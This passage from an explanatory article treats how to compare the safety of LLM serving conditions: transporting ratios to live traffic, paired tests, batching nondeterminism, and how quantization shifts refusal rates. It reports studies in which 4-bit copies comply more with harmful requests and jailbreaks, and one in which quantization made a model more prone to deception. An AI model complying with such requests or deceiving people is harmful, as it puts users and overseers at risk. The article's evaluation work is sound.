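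The formula also requires that the serving condition not change the traffic. If B refuses more often and users reword their requests in response, the shares under B differ from those under A, and the calculation again depends on the baseline rates.

### What it takes to transport a comparison

The formula still contains the shares $w_k$, which an outside evaluator may not know. She can do without them if she can justify an assumption about how B's effect varies between kinds of request. If B multiplies the unsafe rate by the same factor $\rho$ for every kind, the factor comes out of the sum:

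$$r_B = \sum_k w_k\,\rho\, r_{A,k} = \rho\, r_A .$$

The live ratio is then $\rho$ for any traffic mix. If B instead adds the same amount $d$ to every rate, the live difference is $d$ for any mix, because the shares add up to one. If B raises every kind's rate but by different amounts, the live rate also rises, by an amount that depends on the mix.

The assumption about direction is the weakest, since it follows from either a constant ratio above 1 or a constant positive difference. The ratio and the difference are rarely both constant. For example, a ratio of 1.2 adds two percentage points to a rate of 10% but only 0.002 points to a rate of 0.01%.

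The chatbot in the earlier example produces 24.4 unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests under condition A. In a test of harmful requests, its unsafe rate is 10% under A and 12% under B. The table shows its live rate under B, in unsafe outputs per 100,000 total requests, for two assumptions about the other kinds of request.

| Kind of request | A | B, if every rate rises by a factor of 1.2 | B, if only harmful requests are affected |
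|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9.9 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| Borderline | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Harmful | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| All | 24.4 | 29.3 | 26.4 |
| Ratio to A | | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The test result is the same in both cases, but the live increase is 4.9 per 100,000 in one and 2 per 100,000 in the other. The ratio falls to 1.08 because a live ratio is an average of the ratios for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the unsafe outputs under A:

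$$\frac{r_B}{r_A} = \sum_k \frac{w_k r_{A,k}}{r_A}\,\rho_k , \qquad \rho_k = \frac{r_{B,k}}{r_{A,k}} .$$

Harmful requests produce 41% of the unsafe outputs under A, so if the ratio is 1.2 for harmful requests and 1 for all others, the live ratio is about 1.08. If the harmful share of traffic rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, harmful requests produce 68% of the unsafe outputs, and the live ratio rises to about 1.14 with no change to the model or to either serving condition. The live ratio therefore depends on the baseline rates, unlike the difference, unless the ratio is the same for every kind of request.

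A constant difference is plausible only when the kinds of request start from similar rates, and for this chatbot they don't. Adding two points to every rate would raise the benign rate from 0.01% to 2.01% and the live rate to 2,024 per 100,000. If B had lowered the test rate by two points instead, a constant difference would be impossible, because a benign rate of 0.01% can't fall by two points.

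Each assumption covers only the kinds of request in the test. A test of harmful requests provides no evidence about $\rho_k$ or $d_k$ for benign ones, and if the benign rate fell by about a fifth, that would cancel the rise of 2 per 100,000. Adding the missing kinds to the test would help, but benign failures are so rare that their ratio is hard to measure. An evaluator can at least check whether the harmful and borderline prompts have similar ratios. If they don't, she has little reason to extend either ratio to benign requests.

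Sometimes knowing how a change works is enough to tell which way it can move the unsafe rate, without such a test. Suppose B is the same model as A with a filter that either passes a response unchanged or replaces it with a fixed refusal. If the safety rule counts that refusal as safe, the filter can't turn a safe output into an unsafe one, so in single exchanges B can't have a higher unsafe rate than A for any kind of request, including kinds nobody tested. Compression and batching don't guarantee this, because both can make outputs safer or less safe.

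### How medicine carries effects between populations

Doctors regularly apply a trial's relative effect to a baseline risk that the trial didn't measure. Cates explains in *Relatively absolute (one size may not fit all)* that if a treatment's relative effect is stable across baseline risks, one can calculate its absolute effect for any given baseline. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplies the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6. It prevents 80 of the 200 strokes expected among 1,000 patients at moderate risk, and 6 of the 15 expected among 1,000 patients at mild risk. Although the relative effect is the same in both groups, a doctor has to treat about 13 patients at moderate risk to prevent one stroke, compared with about 167 at mild risk.

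An operator can use a test's ratio in the same way if she has a live baseline to multiply it by. The 29.3 in the table is 1.2 times 24.4, and only the 1.2 comes from the comparative test. Medical guideline developers face a similar problem. According to *Variability of relative treatment effect among populations* (Murad, Wang and colleagues, 2024), guideline developers estimate baseline risk from the event rate in the trials' control groups and assume that the relative effect is the same in populations at low, moderate and high risk.

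Medical statisticians disagree about how safe that assumption is, and Colnet and colleagues collect opinions from both sides. One guide for clinicians advises assuming a constant risk ratio unless evidence suggests otherwise. Some critics reply that the risk ratio depends so heavily on the baseline that researchers should use the odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. Others suspect that in some sets of trials no measure stays constant across trials.

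The largest comparison among these sources, *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis*, covers 3,873 sets of trials with yes-or-no outcomes. It finds that risk differences vary more from trial to trial, on average, than the two relative measures, risk ratios and odds ratios, which are about equally consistent. There are many exceptions, and some sets of trials agree almost perfectly on one measure but disagree widely on another. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, also note the objection to some evidence of this type that statistical tests for inconsistency tend to reject more often for risk differences than for odds ratios.

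Another drawback of the odds ratio is that it can be the same for every kind of request yet different for live traffic as a whole. In a constructed example from Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is about 0.17 both among women and among everyone else, but 0.26 in the whole population. The discrepancy largely disappears when unsafe outputs are rare, because odds are then almost the same as rates.

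### Choosing a measure from the mechanism

Another way to choose a measure is to ask how the treatment works. Colnet and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a city forces its residents to play Russian roulette, which kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived the period. In a city where 1% would have died anyway, mortality rises to 17.5%. In a city where 5% would have died anyway, it rises to 20.8%. The risk ratio is 17.5 in the first city and about 4.2 in the second, and the risk difference falls slightly, from 16.5 to 15.8 percentage points. Only the ratio of the survival rates is the same in both cities, at five-sixths, because the gun can kill only people who would otherwise have lived.

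*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) generalizes the point. Under certain assumptions about what determines whether a treatment affects a given person, the risk ratio is stable when the treatment lowers risk, and the survival ratio is stable when it raises risk. In a safety test, a filter that catches a fixed fraction of unsafe outputs would have a stable risk ratio. A faulty serving condition that makes a fixed fraction of otherwise safe outputs unsafe would have a stable ratio of safe rates.

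These choices matter much more for safety tests than for most medical trials, because an adversarial test has a far higher baseline than live traffic. The table starts from the test result of 10% under A and 12% under B and shows what follows if each measure, in turn, is constant across the three kinds of request.

| Measure assumed constant | Value on the test | Live rate under B, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
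| Ratio of unsafe rates | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Odds ratio | 1.23 | 29.7 |
| Difference in unsafe rates | 2 points | 2,024 |
| Ratio of safe rates | 0.978 | 2,246 |

*A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* warns that the choice between a relative and an absolute measure may be especially important when the event is rare, and here the predictions differ by a factor of more than 75. Under the rule about harmful treatments, 2,246 would be the correct prediction because compression raised the unsafe rate, but the rule's assumptions fail here. The prediction requires compression to make 2.2% of all safe answers unsafe, including answers about recipes and train times. A damaged answer about train times is usually wrong or garbled without being unsafe, and whatever makes compression dangerous on harmful requests is mostly absent from benign ones. A constant ratio of unsafe rates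 is a more plausible default for this chatbot, though the experiment that produced the 12% doesn't establish it.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal way to state such assumptions, which they call transportability. Colnet and colleagues explain that, in work building on it, the analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects and marks each mechanism she suspects differs between the two populations. In the roulette example, she would mark background mortality, which differs between the cities, and leave the gun unmarked. For a compressed chatbot, she would mark the traffic mix and the users' phrasing, and decide whether phrasing alters the effect of compression or only the baseline. Unless she makes further assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim's approach allows for the worst case, in which any variable might alter the effect. The diagram can't show which assumptions are true, but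 drawing it requires her to state them before she extends the result.

### Rankings of image classifiers

In an earlier example, from image recognition, comparisons between classifiers were more stable than their absolute scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with their accuracy on new test sets. A classifier's answer counts as correct here if the right label is among its five best guesses. On one of the new sets, the eleven classifiers that had ranked highest on the original test all lost between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. None of the eleven moved more than one place in the ranking, and those that swapped places had been within about 0.1 points of each other on the original test. The difference between any two of them changed by no more than about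 0.3 points.

This resembles a constant difference, which is a reasonable assumption here because all the classifiers started from similar error rates. The result gives weaker support for applying a safety comparison to live traffic, because the new photographs replaced the old ones, whereas harmful test prompts differ from ordinary requests by design. Some changes of data also change rankings, and the classifiers were separate models, not one model under several serving conditions.

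### Pairing the prompts

A second advantage of comparisons is precision within the test. In a paired comparison, the evaluator runs every prompt under both conditions, so neither condition gets an easier set. Suppose she runs 1,000 prompts, and 10% of the outputs are unsafe under A and 12% under B. The labels for each prompt might be as follows.

| | Safe under B | Unsafe under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
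| Safe under A | 865 | 35 | 900 |
| Unsafe under A | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The 950 prompts with the same label under both conditions don't help to show which condition is worse. The other 50 are flips: 35 prompts turn unsafe under B and 15 turn safe. If the two conditions had the same unsafe rate on prompts like these, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With $b$ flips towards unsafe and $c$ towards safe, the statistic is

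$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(35-15)^2}{35+15} = 8.0 .$$

If flips were equally likely in each direction, an imbalance at least as large as 35 out of 50 would occur only about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). When flips are few, it is safer to use an exact version of the test, which treats them as tosses of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version to compare the errors of a Yiddish language model with those of Meta's Llama. For 35 out of 50, the exact p-value is about 0.007.

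Now suppose the evaluator had used 1,000 prompts for A and a different 1,000 for B, and obtained the same 10% and 12%. The standard test for two independent samples divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.12-0.10}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.11 \times 0.89/1000}} \approx 1.4 .$$

With independent samples, the p-value is about 0.15, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Pairing the prompts narrows the interval to about 0.6 to 3.4 points. An evaluator using independent samples would need nearly four times as many prompts for each condition to match that precision.

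The gain comes from the correlation between the two sets of labels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the general formula

$$\operatorname{Var}(B - A) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) .$$

In the example, the variances are 0.090 and 0.106 and the covariance is 0.073, so the correlation is about 0.75. Subtracting twice the covariance reduces the variance of the difference from 0.196 to 0.050. If the labels were uncorrelated, pairing would not reduce the variance, and the evaluator would expect about 196 flips instead of 50.

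### Why the same weights give similar outputs

Two serving conditions for one model usually produce highly correlated outputs because they use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If one condition uses a compressed model, the weights are only approximately the same, because compression stores them less precisely. A request that the model firmly refuses under one condition is likely to get a refusal under the other. Safety labels should change mainly on prompts where the model was already close to switching between refusing and complying.

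Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so running A twice on the same prompts can flip some labels even though the serving condition hasn't changed. Kadadekar removes this source of variation with greedy decoding, which always selects the word with the highest probability under the model. With the prompts, weights and decoding rule all fixed, he can attribute a changed output to the serving condition. However, many deployed chatbots don't use greedy decoding, so a comparison under it may differ from one under the live settings.

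If the evaluator keeps the random word choice, McNemar's test still works, because random flips are equally likely in either direction when the conditions have the same rate. But she can't attribute any particular flip to the serving condition, and the extra flips make a real difference harder to detect. Running A against itself would show how many flips to expect from chance alone, and averaging several answers to each prompt would reduce the effect of chance.

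Wang measures how much each of these steps helps in tests of ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison can detect between two models with about 50% accuracy is 11 points. Either pairing the problems or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also uses 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same saved model. An unpaired analysis can't distinguish the two runs. Pairing gives a z-score of 1.7, and also averaging the results over five consecutive stages of training raises it to 3.5.

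When each model answers each question once, Wang finds that the variance of a paired difference is typically about the same as the variance of one model's scores, or half the variance of an unpaired comparison. In the 1,000-prompt example, it is only a quarter of the unpaired variance because I set just 5% of the labels to flip. Two conditions of the same model could plausibly agree that often, but an evaluator should calculate the correlation from her own results. Miller recommends reporting this correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error.

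Near-duplicate prompts can make a paired comparison look more precise than it is, just as they can for a single rate. Testing several serving conditions at once also raises the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired, clustered method to any number of models and applies it to six of them on 1,497 shared questions. He concludes that claims about which of two models ranks higher are supported only after the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. Six serving conditions would likewise make 15 pairs. One simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 15, giving 0.33%, so the p-value of about 0.5% in the example would no longer be significant.

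### When a difference is an effect

A paired test also makes it easier to argue that the serving condition caused the difference. In medicine, a treatment's causal effect on a patient is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both for the same patient. With a language model, an evaluator can run every prompt under both conditions and observe both outputs, provided each run starts afresh and nothing else changes.

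If a tester can run each prompt only once, perhaps because the tool calls are expensive, she can assign each prompt to serving condition A or B at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in difficulty, language, length and every other trait, measured or not. If the unsafe rates then differ by more than chance would produce, that is evidence that the serving condition caused the difference. If she instead sent the long prompts to B because it was cheaper, she couldn't separate the effect of B from the effect of length.

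Randomization is useful in a paired test too. If all the A runs take place on Monday and all the B runs on Friday, a software update on Wednesday could explain the difference. Running the conditions in a random order for each prompt guards against this. The test still measures the combined effect of everything that distinguishes B from A, such as lower numerical precision and a new system prompt.

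Random assignment supports the causal conclusion only for the prompts in the test, or for the population they represent. Extending that conclusion to live traffic requires an assumption about how B's effect varies between kinds of request.

### Small differences need many prompts

Comparative claims need weaker assumptions than absolute ones, but they can need more data. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, using independent samples, takes 4,670 prompts per condition in a two-sided test or 3,679 in a one-sided test, while 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence. A test can therefore be large enough to put an upper bound on one condition's unsafe rate for prompts like those tested, but too small to show which of two conditions is safer.

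Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed only to the extent that the two conditions fail on the same prompts. Suppose B fixes half of A's failures and adds none, so that outputs change from unsafe to safe on 0.5% of prompts and never the other way. About 1,600 prompts would then give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If B instead fixes all of A's failures but fails on a different 0.5% of prompts, the rates are still 1% and 0.5%, but outputs now change in both directions. The evaluator would need about 4,700 prompts, almost exactly as many as would be needed per condition with independent samples.

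## What have tests of serving conditions found?

Most published tests of serving conditions concern batch size or quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely. Either can change an answer even when the prompt is identical and decoding is greedy. In tests so far, changing the batch size has changed very few safety labels. Quantization to 4 bits per weight can have a much larger effect, but the results range from a 68-point fall in refusals to a modest rise, depending on the model, who quantized it, and how.

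### How batching can change an answer

Under greedy decoding, also called a temperature of zero, the same prompt ought to give the same answer. It often doesn't, because computers round the result of each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1 .$$

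In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because the other number is so much larger. The order of the additions therefore affects the total.

A language model computes each of its internal numbers by adding up many products. The low-level routines that do this, called kernels, split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the batch size. The arithmetic for the same request can therefore differ slightly between a busy server and a quiet one. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies.

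The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which word is most probable. But suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4001 as its first word and "Sure" 0.4000. A rounding difference can reverse their order, and because every later word depends on the earlier ones, the model may then write a full answer instead of a refusal. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

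### What quantization does to the weights

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated. These copies are about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable, and a third party often makes them with a single command.

A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of sixteen evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.30, those values are 0.04 apart, and a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.10. An 8-bit copy uses 256 values, so its largest rounding error is about 17 times smaller.

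Other methods round differently. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values, while Q4_K_M is a 4-bit scheme from llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Two copies with the same number of bits per weight can therefore contain different rounding errors. These errors are present for every request, whereas batch size changes with the load on the server.

### Four studies of batching

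Kadadekar's paper on batching combines four studies, which he labels A to D. All four are paired comparisons.

Study A covers three models with one to three billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias, and ordinary capability questions serve as a control. Each row of results compares one prompt across conditions. Under automated scoring, safety labels flipped in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%. A reviewer read 63 candidate flips and judged 17 genuine. The other 46 were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected flip rate at about 0.16%.

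The review also weakens the case that batching affects safety more than capability, because the comparison of 0.51% with 0.14% relies on the automated labels. Study A doesn't establish whether batching makes outputs more or less safe, either. A separate audit of the changed rows counted 26 flips towards unsafe and 18 towards safe. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The study does support the claim that batch size can change a few refusals in these three models.

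Study B extends the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The safety flip rate was 0.94 times the capability flip rate, so the apparent excess in Study A did not generalize. Safety flip rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Of the 240 safety flips, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. If flips were independent and equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would almost never occur, but they are not independent because the same prompts recur at several batch sizes. Unlike in Study A, nobody reviewed the automated labels by hand.

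Kadadekar found no detectable link between a model's flip rate and its type of safety training. Flip rates were higher in models where batching changed the wording of more outputs (correlation 0.91, 95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Part of that correlation is automatic, since a label can't flip under a fixed scorer unless the text changes. It is still useful because an operator can compare texts at two batch sizes before collecting any safety labels.

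Study C tests whether one user's prompt affects another user's answer under continuous batching, in which a server adds new requests to a batch as earlier ones finish. Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. This had no aggregate effect that Kadadekar could find, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate in Study A. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 were towards unsafe (90%, with an interval of 75% to 97%).

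That imbalance is hard to attribute to chance, although it runs in the opposite direction from Study B's. Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch, which makes any real effect harder to detect. He does not consider 31 flips enough reason for operators to separate requests by content.

To test the mechanism in Study D, Kadadekar took 55 rows that had flipped in Study A and reran them on one server, using both the standard and the batch-invariant kernels of vLLM, a widely used serving program. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, no label or text changed.

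He selected rows that had already flipped, so 22 out of 55 doesn't measure how common flips are. The comparison between 22 and 0 is still fair because both kernels received the same rows. It supports the claim that, on this server and with these models, the flips depended on kernels whose arithmetic changes with the batch.

These findings come from a workshop paper by one independent researcher. Most of the models have one to three billion parameters, and the corrected rate depends on a single reviewer. Kadadekar excludes very large models, production clusters that split a model across many chips, and random word choice from his conclusions. His flip rates don't measure the unsafe-output rate in live traffic, because they count changes from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe on a prompt set full of harmful requests. A flip rate of 0.16% would leave the unsafe-output rate unchanged if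 half the flips went each way. He recommends testing quantization first, because it had much larger effects in his companion studies, and then testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that the operator will use.

### Quantization moves models in different directions

Kaya tests 4-bit copies of three chat models with three to four billion parameters, using greedy decoding. In one test, the model receives 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant answer already written. In the other, it receives 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the whole answer itself. The table gives the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful or compliant replies from the original to the 4-bit copy, with intervals in brackets.

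| Model | Answer already begun | Model begins its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | −2.3 (−6.5 to 2.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 (−3.0 to 3.0) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 (−3.6 to 0.4) | +3.8 (0.2 to 7.5) |

The intervals are 95% intervals, except the lower two in the middle column, which are 90%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are significant. An automated judge produced these labels. Kaya's own labels for a sample of the replies also show an increase for Qwen2.5-3B, but the estimate is much larger and less certain, at 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4).

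The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. In an exploratory comparison, the copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points (1.4 to 10.0), so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

Kaya also tested 8-bit copies as an example of a nearly harmless change. In the test with the answer already begun, the copies' labels differed from the originals' on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. The overall rates barely moved because almost as many labels changed in one direction as in the other. An evaluator who counted only the changed labels could have mistaken this instability for a loss of safety.

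These results support comparisons of particular copies on particular prompts. The 45.0% is a compliance rate among jailbreak attempts, and Kaya doesn't estimate how common such attempts are in ordinary use. The other test is even further from normal use, because Kaya starts the model's answer to make weak refusals easier to detect. Kaya also points out that someone with a copy of the weights could simply remove the safety training.

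*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization significantly reduced refusals of harmful requests in four of the eight models tested and had no significant effect in the other four. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and were tested on the 520 AdvBench requests. The 4-bit format was NF4, which rounds the weights but keeps the calculations at 16 bits. The share of requests not refused rose by 4.0 to 18.5 points in the four models with significant effects and changed by between −1.2 and +0.8 points in the others.

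After adjusting the automated labels with human ones, Abbas and colleagues estimate that average harmful compliance across all eight models rose from 28.0% to 30.6% under NF4. The 95% interval for this 2.6-point increase is 1.7 to 3.5, though it assumes that a given combination of automated labels means the same thing at both precisions. The average gives each model equal weight, so it would match a live rate only if users sent nothing but AdvBench requests and used the eight models equally. The increase does support the claim that NF4 made this group of small models less safe on direct harmful requests.

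The same model can refuse less often in one low-precision format and more often in another. SmolLM2-1.7B had the largest increase in non-refusals under 4-bit quantization, 18.5 points, but an 8-bit format reduced its non-refusals by 10.2 points. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, 4-bit quantization raised refusals by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered them by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

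The 8-bit format in this study, LLM.int8(), also makes answers more sensitive to batching. It rounds intermediate numbers as well as the weights, which can magnify small differences caused by the batch. Abbas and colleagues generated SmolLM2-1.7B's replies to the 520 requests twice, in batches of eight, and shuffled the order of the prompts the second time. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical and one refusal label changed. At 8 bits, only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed. The refusal rate still rose by a similar amount from 16 to 8 bits in the two orders, by 9.2 and 10.0 percentage points.

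Under NF4, rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of answers to multiple-choice questions, compared with up to 6.4% under LLM.int8(). Evaluators comparing a 16-bit model with its LLM.int8() version should therefore keep the batches the same. Otherwise, a changed answer could come from either the quantization or the batching.

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, test larger models, with seven to eight billion parameters. They give 450 harmful medical requests to five models, running them at 16 bits and with 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ quantization, and identify refusals by keyword. At 4 bits, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, and that of Meditron-7B, a medical model, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose by 5.6% of its original value, though the paper flags this as a possible scoring error.

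The paper reports all these changes as percentages of the original rate. Qwen lost more than twice as many refusals as Meditron, although its relative fall was smaller (17.8% against 28.3%). The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 12.8 percentage points for Qwen's fall and −0.8 to 6.6 for Meditron's. Only Qwen's interval excludes zero, though a paired analysis would probably narrow both.

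The study supports a comparative claim about GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful medical requests. Its refusal rates do not apply directly to a clinic, because GPT-4 wrote all the requests, 50 for each of nine principles of medical ethics. Twagirayezu and Mitra also found that, at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost very little accuracy on medical exam questions, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

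### Why two copies of one model can differ

Kaya considers two explanations for these mixed results. Refusal may be fragile, so that any disturbance of a certain size pushes a given model in the same direction, or the direction may depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. To distinguish them, Kaya writes the 4-bit copy as $W + E$, where $W$ is the original weights and $E$ the rounding error, and builds other copies with errors of the same size but a different pattern. Kaya makes three by shuffling the values of $E$ within each group of 64 weights, and three by replacing $E$ with random noise.

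On average, these six copies hardly shifted. The change was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (−2.1 to 2.8), compared with +6.2 for the real copy, and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B (−4.0 to 1.8), compared with −10.3 for the real copy. If size alone mattered, the six copies would have shifted in the same direction as the real one.

Kaya also scaled the real error, using copies of the form

$$W + aE, \qquad a = -1,\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ 1,\ 2 .$$

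Behaviour changed almost in proportion to $a$, by 4.6 points per unit for Qwen and −7.2 points for Llama. At $a = -1$, where every error has the opposite sign, each model's estimated shift also reversed. Together these tests are good evidence that the particular rounding errors determined the direction of the shift. The evidence is less complete for Llama, whose three shuffled copies shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, so some of its shift may come from the size of the error alone. Six random copies per model are also too few to show how much they vary.

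With half the real error, Llama's compliance with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower. But the probability it assigned to ordinary text had barely changed, so a routine check of the copy's quality would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, finds much larger examples of the same problem. The paper compares 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose. Seven of those nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68.2 points while its quality score rose by 8.5.

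Kadadekar gives no confidence intervals for the individual changes in refusal rate, but the changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 prompts for each copy. With that many prompts, even an unpaired 95% interval would extend at most about nine percentage points either side of the estimate, so all nine losses would be distinguishable from zero. A second automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and did not change the classification of any of the nine. Both judges are language models, so they could share errors that a human reader would catch.

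A few clear counterexamples are enough to support the paper's main claim, that good text quality can't justify skipping a safety test. The prompts don't have to represent live traffic to support this claim, though they would have to for an estimate of the effect on live traffic.

Several studies tested copies of the same two Llama models and got very different results. In the table, a positive number means the 4-bit copy refused less or complied more than the original.

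| Model | Format | Prompts | Change, in points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | AdvBench | +0.4 | Abbas and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | Harmful requests | +61.8 | Kadadekar |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | Jailbreaks | +1.0 | Kaya |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | Harmful requests | +22.7 | Kadadekar |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | Jailbreaks | −5.2 | Kaya |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | Harmful requests | +20.9 | Kadadekar |

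Safety results for the two GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B moved in opposite directions. The studies used different prompts, scorers and software, so the contrast doesn't prove that rounding errors are responsible. But it does show that a safety result for one file described as "Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ" may not hold for another, so an operator needs a test of the actual file she plans to use.

The two studies agree on Q4_K_M. None of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points according to the judge's labels, and Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two copies tested. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further safety checks. Kaya found no measurement that predicts which copies will shift.

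### Larger models and developers' own formats

Few of these tests go beyond eight billion parameters. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) includes two larger models, Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-Small-24B, the latter with about 24 billion. It quantizes the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text so far, but not the weights. With the cache at 4 bits, Mistral-Small-24B complied with none of the AdvBench requests it had originally refused, and at 3 bits it complied with 1.2% of them.

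Mixtral was less stable. At 4 bits, it complied with 10.6% of the requests it had previously refused, but its overall refusal rate stayed at 72.7%. That works out to about 40 of the 520 requests changing from refusal to compliance and about 40 others changing from compliance to refusal. Comparing only the overall refusal rates would miss these changes. At 2 bits, the refusal rate fell to 6.5%.

This is evidence that moderate cache compression can be safe for a 24-billion-parameter model on direct harmful requests, but it doesn't establish that larger models are generally more robust. At 3 and 4 bits, Gemma-2-9B was nearly as stable as the 24-billion-parameter model, and Mixtral, which has many more parameters than Gemma, was less stable than either.

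*Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that quantizing a model to INT4, a 4-bit format, made it significantly more prone to deception and led it to fulfill more of the unsafe requests in a standard refusal benchmark. Deception was more sensitive to quantization than refusal was. A comparison that measures only refusals could therefore understate the effect of quantization on other kinds of unsafe output.

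*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the closest of these tests to a production setting, compares three release formats of the Beam model on the developer's own safety suite. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% in an 8-bit format and 88.5% in a 4-bit one. It complied with 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless requests, respectively. The report concludes that "quantization maintains safety", and its figures do support the claim that neither quantized format caused refusals to collapse as they did in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies.

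These results don't rule out a small change. The comparison gives no confidence intervals or prompt counts. If the suite contained 1,000 harmful requests, for example, an unpaired confidence interval would extend nearly three percentage points either side of each difference. The percentages also combine every area of harm, so a fall in unsafe outputs in one area could offset a rise in another. At 16 bits, Beam neither refused nor redirected 11.1% of harmful requests, but that rate applies only to the developer's own mix of prompts.

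## How do scoring errors affect rates and comparisons?

In most of these tests, a keyword list or another model labelled the outputs, and some of the labels were wrong, as the manual review in Kadadekar's first batching study showed.

Two numbers describe a scorer's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe outputs that the scorer labels unsafe. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it labels unsafe. If $r$ is the true unsafe rate, the observed rate $m$ is

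$$m = \text{TPR}\cdot r + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-r).$$

Suppose a scorer has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%. On a test of harmful requests with a true unsafe rate of 10%, it gives 9.45%, which is close. In the earlier chatbot's live traffic, where the true rate is 24.4 per 100,000, it gives

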